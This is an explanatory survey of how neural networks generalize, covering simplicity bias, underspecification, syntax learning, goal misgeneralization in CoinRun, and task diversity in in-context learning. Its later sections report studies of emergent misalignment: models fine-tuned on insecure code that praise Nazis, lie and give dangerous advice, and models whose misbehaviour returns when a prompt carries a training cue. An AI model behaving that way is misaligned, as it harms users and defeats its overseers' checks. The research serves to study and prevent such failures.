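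The tendency of random networks to compute simple functions can also give us a way to encode functions. If random weights compute a function with probability P, we can describe it in about log₂(1/P) bits, so common functions get short descriptions. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related PAC-Bayes bound on error, which adds up the probabilities of all functions that fit the data. They used 10,000 training images and divided the ten classes into two groups. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the bound was 13.4 per cent and the actual error was 2.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5 per cent, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32.0 per cent. As expected, the bounds rose when the researchers corrupted more labels.

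Wilson is right that random labels do not contradict learning theory as a whole. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments show only that bounds based on the architecture alone are too weak. But the Occam bound guarantees good results only if training finds a solution with a short description, and it does not explain why training finds one. Wilson cites guess and check as evidence that the optimizer's bias is unnecessary, but this is hard to reconcile with the gap between 82.8 and 96.3 per cent. He also calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards solutions that compress well.

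### When the simplest fit is wrong

How simple a function is depends on how we describe it. The minimum-norm fit to x = (1, 1) and y = 2 was (1, 1), which gives both inputs equal influence. If we change only the units of the second input, making them a tenth of the size, the same data point becomes (1, 10) and the minimum-norm fit becomes about (0.02, 0.2). The second input now contributes 1.98 of the output of 2.

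Architecture has a similar effect. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way. This change makes the task no harder or easier for a fully connected network with random starting weights, because its first layer treats all pixels alike. But a convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and after the rearrangement neighbouring pixels are barely related, so a rule that was simple for this network becomes complicated. The Occam bound holds for any code fixed in advance, but an unsuitable code gives long descriptions, which make the bound loose or uninformative.

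A preference for simple functions can also be too strong for the task. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, networks with small initial weights most often learned a function simpler than the target. These functions fit all the training cases but gave wrong answers on some of the others.

The simplest fit can also depend on a feature that is missing from later data. In the toy example by Chatterjee and Zielinski, the shared sixth feature could be a watermark on every training image. Without the watermark, the output for the first training example falls from 1 to 0.2, while the memorizing weights still give 1. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and others argued that networks can rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore others that predict equally well. The Occam bound does not apply here, because it only covers new examples from the same source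 as the training data.

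## When the training examples fit more than one rule

If all the cat images in a training set, and no others, carry the same watermark, the watermark predicts the label as well as the animal does. Unlike random labels, these labels follow a real rule, but a second rule fits them equally well. Researchers have built training sets like this to find out which rule a network learns, and they have found the same ambiguity in ordinary training data.

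### Two ways to form a question

English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. Someone who has heard only simple sentences could explain this by either of two rules.

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The zebra does chuckle. | Does the zebra chuckle? | Does the zebra chuckle? |
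| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |

The rules produce different questions only when a relative clause with its own auxiliary comes before the main auxiliary. The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear such questions and that they all learn the main-clause rule anyway. He concluded that humans have an innate preference for rules about sentence structure. Other linguists have disputed how rare such questions are.

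McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested whether neural networks have such a preference. They trained sequence-to-sequence networks, in which one part reads a sentence and another writes the output, to copy statements and to turn them into questions. The copying examples included sentences like the third one in the table, but the question examples did not, so both rules fitted all the training data.

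McCoy and colleagues then asked the networks to form questions from sentences of the third kind and looked at the first word of each question. This was nearly always one of the two auxiliaries, so a score of 1 means a network follows the main-clause rule and a score near 0 means it moves the first auxiliary. They compared three types of recurrent unit, the component that updates the network's memory after each word. They also varied the attention, which lets the network look back at the input as it writes the question. Location-based attention picks a position without using the word there, while content-based attention uses the word. The table gives the median score of 100 networks of each kind.

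| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | failed the ordinary test | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With content-based attention, the median network of each type wrote every sentence in the ordinary test set correctly. These networks still differed in the rule they followed, with scores of 0.64, 0.17 and 0.01.

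Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs seems to come from how easily they can count. A GRU keeps the values in its memory between −1 and 1, but some of an LSTM's values can grow without limit, which makes it easier to keep track of positions in a sentence. McCoy and colleagues added a limit to the LSTM with location-based attention, and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.43. When they removed the limit from the GRU, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.54.

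Chance also affected the results. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored from 0.17 to 0.90, although they differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Only the networks that received the correct grammatical tree of each sentence followed the structural rule both on this task and on a second one, changing the tense of verbs. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as humans do may require an architecture with syntactic structure built in, at least for learners that have only text.

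### Predicting the whole sentence

Later experiments with transformers weakened that conclusion. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reported that ordinary transformers can switch to the structural rule long after their scores on familiar kinds of sentences have levelled off. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that the training objective also affects which rule they learn.

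One study trained transformers from scratch on five tasks whose training data fitted both a structural and a linear rule, using five objectives. One objective was next-token prediction over the whole sequence. If a statement and its question total 21 tokens, the last ten of which are the question, this objective sums the loss over all 21. Another, the sequence-to-sequence objective, sums it over only the question's ten.

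Nearly all the networks scored close to 100 per cent on sentences like those in training. Only next-token prediction gave consistently high scores on sentences where the rules give different answers. Its average on English questions was about 75 per cent over five runs, because some runs learned the structural rule perfectly and others did not. A GRU also learned the structural rule for questions when trained to predict every token, but not when trained with the sequence-to-sequence loss, so the earlier results had depended on the objective as well as the architecture.

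A transformer may not need a loss on every token to learn the structural rule. One trained to predict only the question's tokens, one at a time from left to right, learned the rule perfectly in three of five runs when it had 12 layers.

Moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule, so a preference for simple solutions would seem to favour it. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this changes when a network has to predict the whole sentence, because a single structural description can cover many relations between words that would otherwise each need a linear rule. They tested the idea by writing grammars for one task, making a verb agree with its subject, and scoring each grammar with Bayes' rule:

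P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

The first factor on the right is high if the grammar makes the observed sentences likely, and the second is high if the grammar is simple. Transformers tended to generalize by structure when a structural grammar had the higher product of the two. In one case a linear grammar had the higher product, and the transformers did not learn the structural rule.

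### Both rules in one network

A network that follows one rule may still contain the other. Ahuja and colleagues examined this by switching off attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, without changing any weights. After 15,000 training steps, their network formed 30 per cent of the difficult questions correctly. Keeping one set of heads gave a smaller network that formed all of these questions correctly, while keeping another set gave one that got them all wrong but still handled the familiar sentences perfectly. The first-auxiliary rule would produce the same results as this second network.

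The researchers chose the heads by looking at 100 of the difficult sentences, so the search itself could have produced the rules. To check, they ran the same search on networks with random weights and found neither rule, so both were probably already in the trained network.

The researchers could still find the two smaller networks through most of the rest of training, even as the full network moved towards the structural rule. When they supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fitted only the structural rule, the full network learned that rule within a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find the other rule inside it.

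Ordinary sentences can also push a network towards one rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that networks tend towards the structural rule when sentences with a clause embedded in the middle are frequent. It also found that training runs gave inconsistent results when several rules competed, and stable results when a network had learned one general rule, whether structural or linear.

These results do not settle how children learn. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cautions that most of the successes come from artificial data.

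### One hundred copies of BERT

Experimenters made the question data ambiguous on purpose by removing the sentences that would have shown which rule was right. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, looked for similar ambiguity in a standard dataset that was not designed to be ambiguous. They took BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a particular task) 100 times. Every copy began with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top differed.

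The task was natural language inference, in which the model had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On the standard test for the MNLI dataset, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1 per cent of the examples.

The second test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only from its words. This correctly predicts that "The actor and the professor shouted" implies "The professor shouted", but wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".

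On HANS examples where the shared-word shortcut gives the wrong answer, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", one copy got none right and another got 66 per cent. A developer could have learned almost nothing about these differences from the copies' MNLI scores.

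The two kinds of copy also lie in different regions of weight space. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and others that grouping the copies by HANS score gives nearly the same groups as grouping them by the low-loss basin they ended in. All the copies started with the same BERT weights, so small chance differences in fine-tuning led them to separate solutions.

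### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued that this problem is general. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave differently on data from other sources, and the procedure picks among them more or less arbitrarily.

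When the training examples fit more than one rule, separately trained copies of a network will have different defects. A flaw in the data can instead push every copy the same way. In one set of medical images, for example, surgeons had drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they thought were cancerous. A network has to use the ink to get the best possible score on these images, so every copy should have the same defect.

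This difference gives a test for underspecification:

1. Train the same model several times, changing only something that should not matter, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights.
2. Check that all the copies score about the same on ordinary held-out data.
3. Run stress tests, which might compare groups of patients, add noise to images, or change one detail of an input and see whether the answer changes.
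4. Look at the spread. If every copy gets worse by a similar amount, the cause is probably a mismatch between the training data and the stress test. If some copies do much worse than others, the training data did not determine the behaviour.

D'Amour and colleagues tried this on production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and the prediction of clinical events from health records, and found underspecification in all of them. They also reported that requiring the right behaviour need not reduce the ordinary test score, which makes sense if some of the models with equal scores already behave that way.

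A follow-up, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), trained sets of models on the same data under constraints that made them differ, and measured underspecification by how many could fit the data. This method can find only the differences that those constraints bring out.

BERT and the systems that D'Amour and colleagues studied are small and old by present standards, but much larger models vary similarly across seeds after fine-tuning, as the experiments with GPT-4.1 below illustrate.

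### An agent that runs past the coin

A reward in reinforcement learning, like a training loss, can fit more than one rule. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training the coin is always at the right end, so the rules "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward.

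In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and others trained an agent on a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin. They called this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skill at the game but used it to pursue a goal the developers did not intend.

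The rate at which an agent gets the coin can be misleading, because an agent can get the coin without having learned to seek it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and got the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

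Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied an agent of the same type and found signs that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. The agent may therefore have failed to detect the coin, rather than detecting it and ignoring it. Training had not required it to tell the coin apart from the end of the level.

Changing the training levels solved the problem in a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to find them anywhere in a level. As with the extra question examples, a limited amount of data that distinguished the two rules was enough to teach the intended one.

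### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The same problem arises when developers fine-tune a language model on a narrow task. Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned chat models on examples in which the assistant always answered coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. Afterwards the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and others called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

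At least two rules fit training examples of insecure code. One is to write insecure code when someone asks for code. A broader rule is to behave like a malicious assistant in general, which also produces insecure code. The training loss only compares the predicted code with the code in the data, so both rules can have the same loss.

Two control datasets show that the rest of the example affects which rule a model learns. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes both. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither control made the models misbehave broadly on the standard questions. The second is more informative because the model had to produce exactly the same code and only the stated reason was different.

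### Why the broad rule wins

The broad rule covers more than the training data require, so its advantage needs an explanation. Turner, Soligo and others found that a very small change to a model is enough to produce the effect. They used rank-1 adapters, which leave the original weights alone and add a correction to a layer's output for each input x:

correction = u (v·x)

Here u and v are lists of numbers that training adjusts. Every correction points in the direction u, and v determines only its size. A narrow solution would need a v that gives a large number for coding requests and a number close to zero for everything else, while a broad solution can apply the correction to most inputs. The broad solution is therefore plausibly easier to find, although the formula does not rule out the narrow one.

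Soligo and others (2026) later compared the two solutions directly. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution is much easier to reach, judged by measures of efficiency and stability. The explanation of grokking also used efficiency, which there meant getting the same logits from smaller weights.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying the schedule that sets the size of the training steps. They searched for a run with a lower training loss than another run and better behavior on unrelated questions. The differences they found shrank as they collected more answers per question, which suggests that most were noise. In most of their comparisons, models misbehaved more as the training loss fell. They tried schedules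 on only one model and dataset, so this shows that changing the schedule is not an easy way to reach a narrow solution, but it does not show that none exists.

In the same study, models trained on the most downvoted chemistry answers from the website Stack Overflow also misbehaved broadly, but so did models trained on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. The effect of the upvoted answers is hard to explain if models simply learn malice from malicious examples. Another possibility is that any further training can overwrite some of the earlier safety training.

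A 2026 critique of misalignment research, also titled *Position*, gives similar evidence from models fine-tuned on unusual tastes, with no malicious content. Among coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.88 per cent) were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52 per cent) after training on scatological preferences. An earlier study had reported 4.01 per cent for models trained on misaligned code.

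Different datasets also cause different kinds of misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier findings that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give directly harmful recommendations. It calls the reason for the broad effect "contested".

Such models may not follow a broad rule at all. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested models by asking them the same question many times, using questions on which a consistent model should not change its answer. Leading commercial models rarely contradicted themselves, but narrowly fine-tuned models often did, including on questions about AI safety. The researchers suspect that many of the fine-tuned models are simply broken, in which case results from them may not carry over to realistic training.

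### Inoculation prompting

The control in which users asked for insecure code suggests a way to choose between the rules. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added to every training example a short instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and left it out when they used the model.

In a simple test, GPT-4.1 was trained on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

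Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising to the model, so training changes the model less. The cross-entropy formula shows how this could work. If a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.605, and gradient descent pushes up that word's logit with a strength of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Suppose the instruction alone raises the probability to 0.9. The loss is then 0.105 and the push is only 0.1. These probabilities are made up, but Tan and colleagues did find that the model's general tendency to answer in Spanish grew much less during training with the instruction.

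They then applied the method to emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code misbehaved far less on other topics when the training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", although they still wrote insecure code when asked for code. The same instruction also worked for a dataset about exploiting flaws in tests and for one about unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues interpret the last result as a sign that the model treats even odd preferences as evidence of bad intent.

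The instruction has to describe the behaviour. A specific instruction telling the model that its code often has a subtle error also worked, but a very similar one telling it only that it writes code for users did not. In another experiment, a small model first learned that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same approach with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

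### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues found that many inoculated models had learned a third rule instead of the narrow one, namely to misbehave when the prompt resembles the training examples. They found the same pattern after other common remedies, such as mixing in harmless examples or training on them afterwards. The table compares the rate of misaligned answers on standard questions with the rate when the prompt contains a cue from training.

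| Training | Standard questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with poison | 0% | 8.7% (a question about a fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% (answer as a Python string) |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% (answer as a Python string) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users asked for as teaching material | near 0% | 7.1% (a teaching request) |

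In the original control, a legitimate reason for the insecure code seemed to prevent broad misbehaviour. The last row shows that in GPT-4.1 it had instead made the misbehaviour depend on a reason of that kind. GPT-4o models trained on the same data showed almost no such effect.

An inoculation prompt can itself become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question had the same unusual format as the training questions. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten almost never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction, but did so nearly every time when given the training instruction. "Never adopt any unexpected characters"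 also brought the behaviour back at substantial rates. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90 per cent of the time, although they differed only in their random seed.

Training on a model's own responses reduces the problem. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the training instruction was present, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after learning from its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after learning from another model's. The result is relevant to Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its own models, where a model normally learns from its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples.

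A later variant marks the unwanted examples with an invented word instead of an ordinary instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that every cue containing the word increased misbehaviour, and the models often misbehaved even when the prompt negated the instruction. Ordinary English synonyms for the word often had the same effect, although the strength of the effect varied widely between random seeds.

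## Task diversity: memorizing tasks or learning them from the prompt

Given a prompt with a few solved examples of a task, a transformer can often solve new cases of it without any change to its weights. This in-context learning can work in two ways. The network may have stored the tasks it met in training and use the examples to recognize one of them, in which case it fails on any other task. Or it may work out the task from the examples, which lets it solve tasks it never met in training. Task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training data, strongly affects which of these the network learns to do.

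### Linear regression in a prompt

Researchers often study this with linear regression, because they can calculate the best possible answers. Each training sequence is a list of pairs x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where

y = w·x + noise

The slope w stays the same throughout a sequence but never appears in it. After each x, the network predicts the y that follows. A sequence with slope 2 might begin 1, 2.1, 3, 5.8, and if the next x is 2, a good prediction is about 4. The targets are numbers rather than words, so the training loss is average squared error instead of cross-entropy.

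Each slope is a task. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a fixed pool of M slopes before training, and every training sequence used a slope from this pool. Each sequence had new inputs and noise, so a network could lower its loss by memorizing the M slopes but not by memorizing sequences.

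### The two ideal predictors

Someone who knew the whole pool could make the best possible predictions for the training sequences as follows:

1. For each stored slope wᵢ, add up the squared errors it would make on the examples so far: Eᵢ = Σ (y − wᵢ·x)².
2. Give that slope the weight exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, and divide by the sum of all the weights.
3. Average the stored slopes using these weights, and multiply the result by the next x.

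Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) estimator. It is the ideal memorizing solution, and no other predictor has a lower expected loss on the training sequences.

The ideal generalizing solution is ridge regression, which needs no list of slopes. It estimates the slope directly from the examples:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs so far, one per row, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. With one-dimensional inputs the formula is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). The σ² shrinks the estimated slope, much as weight decay shrinks a network's weights. No predictor does better when the slope is drawn directly from a standard normal distribution, which is also how Raventós and colleagues drew their pool.

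Suppose the pool contains only the slopes +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. A new task has slope 0.2, and the prompt gives one example, x = 1 and y = 0.2. Slope +1 misses by 0.8 and slope −1 by 1.2, so their squared errors are 0.64 and 1.44, and their weights are exp(−1.28) = 0.278 and exp(−2.88) = 0.056. Dividing the weights by their sum gives 0.83 and 0.17. The memorizing predictor therefore estimates the slope as 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66, while ridge regression gives 0.2 / 1.25 = 0.16.

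The table also shows the estimates after four such examples, and the estimates for a task in the pool. The noise happens to be zero in every example.

| Examples in the prompt | New slope 0.2: memorizing | New slope 0.2: ridge | Stored slope 1: memorizing | Stored slope 1: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.19 | 1.000 | 0.94 |

On the new task, the memorizing predictor puts more probability on a wrong slope as it sees more examples. After four examples, it favours a slope of +1 over −1 by about 600 to 1, and it gives every other slope zero probability. On the stored task, it is nearly right after one example, while ridge regression still estimates the slope too low after four. The training loss covers only stored tasks, so it favours memorizing.

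### From 64 tasks to a million

Raventós and colleagues used inputs with eight coordinates, so each slope was a list of eight numbers. Each sequence had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. Their base model was a transformer with eight layers and vectors of 128 numbers, trained on 128 million sequences. They compared its predictions with those of both ideal predictors, on new sequences with slopes from the pool and on sequences with slopes from outside it.

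With pools of up to about 64 (2⁶) slopes, the transformer's error closely matched the memorizing predictor's. Its error was close to the best possible on slopes from the pool but much higher than ridge regression's on new slopes. The usual test on held-out sequences would not have revealed this, because those sequences use slopes from the pool. To find the problem, a developer would have to test on slopes left out of training.

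With larger pools, the transformer moved from the memorizing predictor towards ridge regression, and its error on new slopes fell. With 2¹⁰ (1,024) slopes in the pool, it did better than the memorizing predictor but worse than ridge regression on slopes midway between two stored ones. With 2¹⁵ (32,768), it matched ridge regression on these slopes.

With 2¹⁵ slopes in the pool, the memorizing predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. The size of the pool therefore does not explain the result, although a very large pool could make the two ideal predictors nearly the same, since some stored slope would always be close to the right one. Raventós and colleagues also blurred the stored slopes to imitate a network that remembers them imprecisely. Even with the best amount of blur, this predictor did worse than the transformer on new tasks once the pool had at least 2¹³ slopes.

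On slopes from the pool, the transformer therefore had a higher loss than the memorizing predictor would have had. It generalized because it did not reach the minimum training loss.

### The threshold

The change from one predictor to the other looks gradual when every network trains on the same number of sequences. Raventós and colleagues found a sharper boundary by doubling and then quadrupling the batch size, so that networks trained on more sequences from the same pool of slopes. With up to 2¹⁴ slopes, the extra training made networks memorize the slopes better and behave less like ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ or more, it made them behave more like ridge regression, "at the expense of higher training loss". The threshold for the base model therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 slopes. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size put the threshold in the same range.

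The networks above the threshold might have memorized their pools with more training. To test this, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers, for two million steps. Its threshold was about 2¹¹·⁵, or 2,900 tasks, and did not change when training lasted four times as long.

During these runs, the small networks with small pools first became more like ridge regression, then less like it. The turning point came later for larger pools, at a step roughly proportional to M⁰·⁴⁷, so a pool four times as large took about twice as long to reach it. Above 2¹⁰ slopes this pattern broke down, and the networks were still approaching ridge regression when training ended. They might have turned back with longer training, but the break is hard to explain by slow memorization alone.

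The weights show a similar division. Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of a small network trained on 2¹³ or more slopes with those of a network trained on unlimited slopes. The averaged network had nearly as low a training loss as the two originals. When the first network was trained on fewer slopes, the averaged network was much worse. Networks trained on large pools of slopes seem to end in the same low-loss region as networks that never see a slope twice.

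The threshold is also not specific to ridge regression. In one experiment the slopes came from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not the best predictor. The threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, and above it the networks approached the performance of a network trained on unlimited slopes from that distribution.

### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues varied the training settings and the size of the network:

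| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| More weight decay | lower |
| More layers (small model) | higher |
| Longer vectors (small model) | higher |
| Longer vectors (base model) | none |
| 8, 16 and 32 input coordinates | about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ |

Weight decay has a drawback, because networks trained with more of it were further from ridge regression once they had passed the threshold. The effect of size fits the idea that a larger network can memorize more tasks. If so, the base model was already large enough that its width didn't matter, as Raventós and colleagues suspect.

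To compare input sizes, they used a larger transformer and kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coordinates doubled. This is slower than the growth in the number of slopes needed to cover all directions at a given spacing, which is exponential in the number of coordinates. With a pool of 2²⁰ slopes, about a million, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at every size, and the memorizing predictor moved further from it as coordinates were added.

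Why a threshold exists at all is a separate question, since the loss favours memorizing at every pool size.

### Similar results on other tasks

Earlier work had already linked diversity to in-context learning. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then one more character for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorize the label or copy it from earlier in the sequence. Going from 100 to 1,600 kinds of character made the networks better at using the sequence to label characters not seen in training, and worse at recalling the labels of familiar ones. For in-context learning to emerge, the training data also had to repeat characters within a sequence.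 Recurrent networks with the same number of weights did not learn in context from the same data. Raventós and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Kirsch and others that showed in-context learning emerging with task diversity on a toy classification task.

Later work has found the change in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the effect of task diversity for regression and for sequences of draws from urns, and calls it "very robust". Lu and others' theory of a simplified form of attention also has a sharp transition. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) confirmed that this transition remains when the training slopes favour some directions over others.

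*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) replaced the slopes with Markov chains and checked each chain separately. With more than about 2⁸ chains in the pool, the network memorized only some of them. A linear extrapolation suggests that it would memorize none above about 5,000. A network between the two extremes can therefore solve some training tasks from memory and others by the general method, and its average loss would not show which tasks it had memorized.

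*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies a simplified model that can be solved mathematically. The training loss falls steadily with either 10 or 100 tasks, but the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls with 100.

### Spread as well as number

Raventós and colleagues used a pool of slopes that pointed in all directions. A large pool can still have little variety if its slopes are nearly the same, so Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how widely the tasks were spread. Each slope was a vector of ten numbers with length 1, so it was a point on a sphere. They chose one point as the centre and trained each network only on slopes within a certain angle of it, from 15 degrees up to 180, which covers the whole sphere. They then tested the networks on slopes at every angle.

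Networks trained on angles below about 120 degrees did well on new slopes from the part of the sphere they were trained on and worse outside it. Networks trained on angles of about 120 degrees or more did about equally well everywhere, including on slopes that pointed directly away from the centre. When Goddard and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.25, the change came at about 135 degrees.

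In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface is at nearly a right angle to any given point, so slopes within 120 degrees of the centre cover about 94 per cent of it, and slopes within 135 degrees cover over 99 per cent. The share covered is unlikely to explain the change, though, because in three dimensions slopes within 120 degrees cover only 75 per cent, and the change still came at about that angle. It also came at the same angle in networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers. The threshold in the number of tasks, however, rose with the number of dimensions and, in small models, with depth.

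With few examples in the prompt, the specialized networks predicted better on slopes from their own region than ordinary least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about the slope in advance. An ideal predictor for the training data would use the same advantage at every angle below 180 degrees. It would do badly on slopes outside the region because it would give them no weight. Networks trained on 45 degrees or more did better than the ideal predictor on those slopes, so here too generalization coincided with an imperfect fit to the training tasks.

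To see how number and spread interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on pools of 4 to 2,048 slopes at each of the twelve angles. There were three outcomes:

| Number of slopes | Spread | New slopes inside the region | New slopes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Any | poor | poor |
| Large | Narrow | good | poor |
| Large | Wide | good | good |

The boundary for good results outside the region is diagonal, so more of one kind of diversity can partly make up for less of the other.

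They found similar changes on a classification task and on a small nonlinear function, though not always at the same angle. They also warn that the inner product, which they use to measure how similar linear tasks are, has no obvious counterpart for more general tasks.

### Directions missing from training

If no training slope has any component in some direction, a network gets no practice in using that input. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, worked this out for a transformer with one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Suppose that half the training slopes have the form (a, 0, 0) and the other half (0, b, 0). Kwon and colleagues prove that, given enough examples in the prompt, the best such network also predicts correctly for slopes like (a, b, 0), although these never occur in training. It cannot handle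 a slope with a third component. If the test slopes are tilted out of the training directions by an angle θ, the error with a long prompt is

q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of training directions. At 30 degrees, sin²θ is 0.25, so the network misses a quarter of the signal however many examples it gets. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a small GPT-2-style transformer.

They argue that networks appear to generalize to new kinds of task because the new tasks are combinations of the old ones. This fits the failure on missing directions, but it does not explain the change at 120 degrees. Even slopes within 15 degrees of a point span all ten dimensions, yet networks trained on them failed elsewhere on the sphere. The theorem assumes unlimited examples in the prompt and slopes centred on zero, which may explain why these results differ from it.

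Their work also explains why a network can learn a mixture of tasks more quickly than a single one. The training loss in such experiments often stays flat for a long time and then drops. When two groups of tasks share some directions, those directions receive the strongest signal, so the network learns them first and then quickly learns the rest.

### Language models

Nobody knows how many tasks a text corpus contains, or where one task ends and another begins. Raventós and colleagues raise this as the main obstacle to applying their result to language. The regression experiments don't show how much task diversity a large language model would need. They do suggest that more text does not always improve in-context learning, because below the diversity threshold, extra data from the same tasks made it worse.

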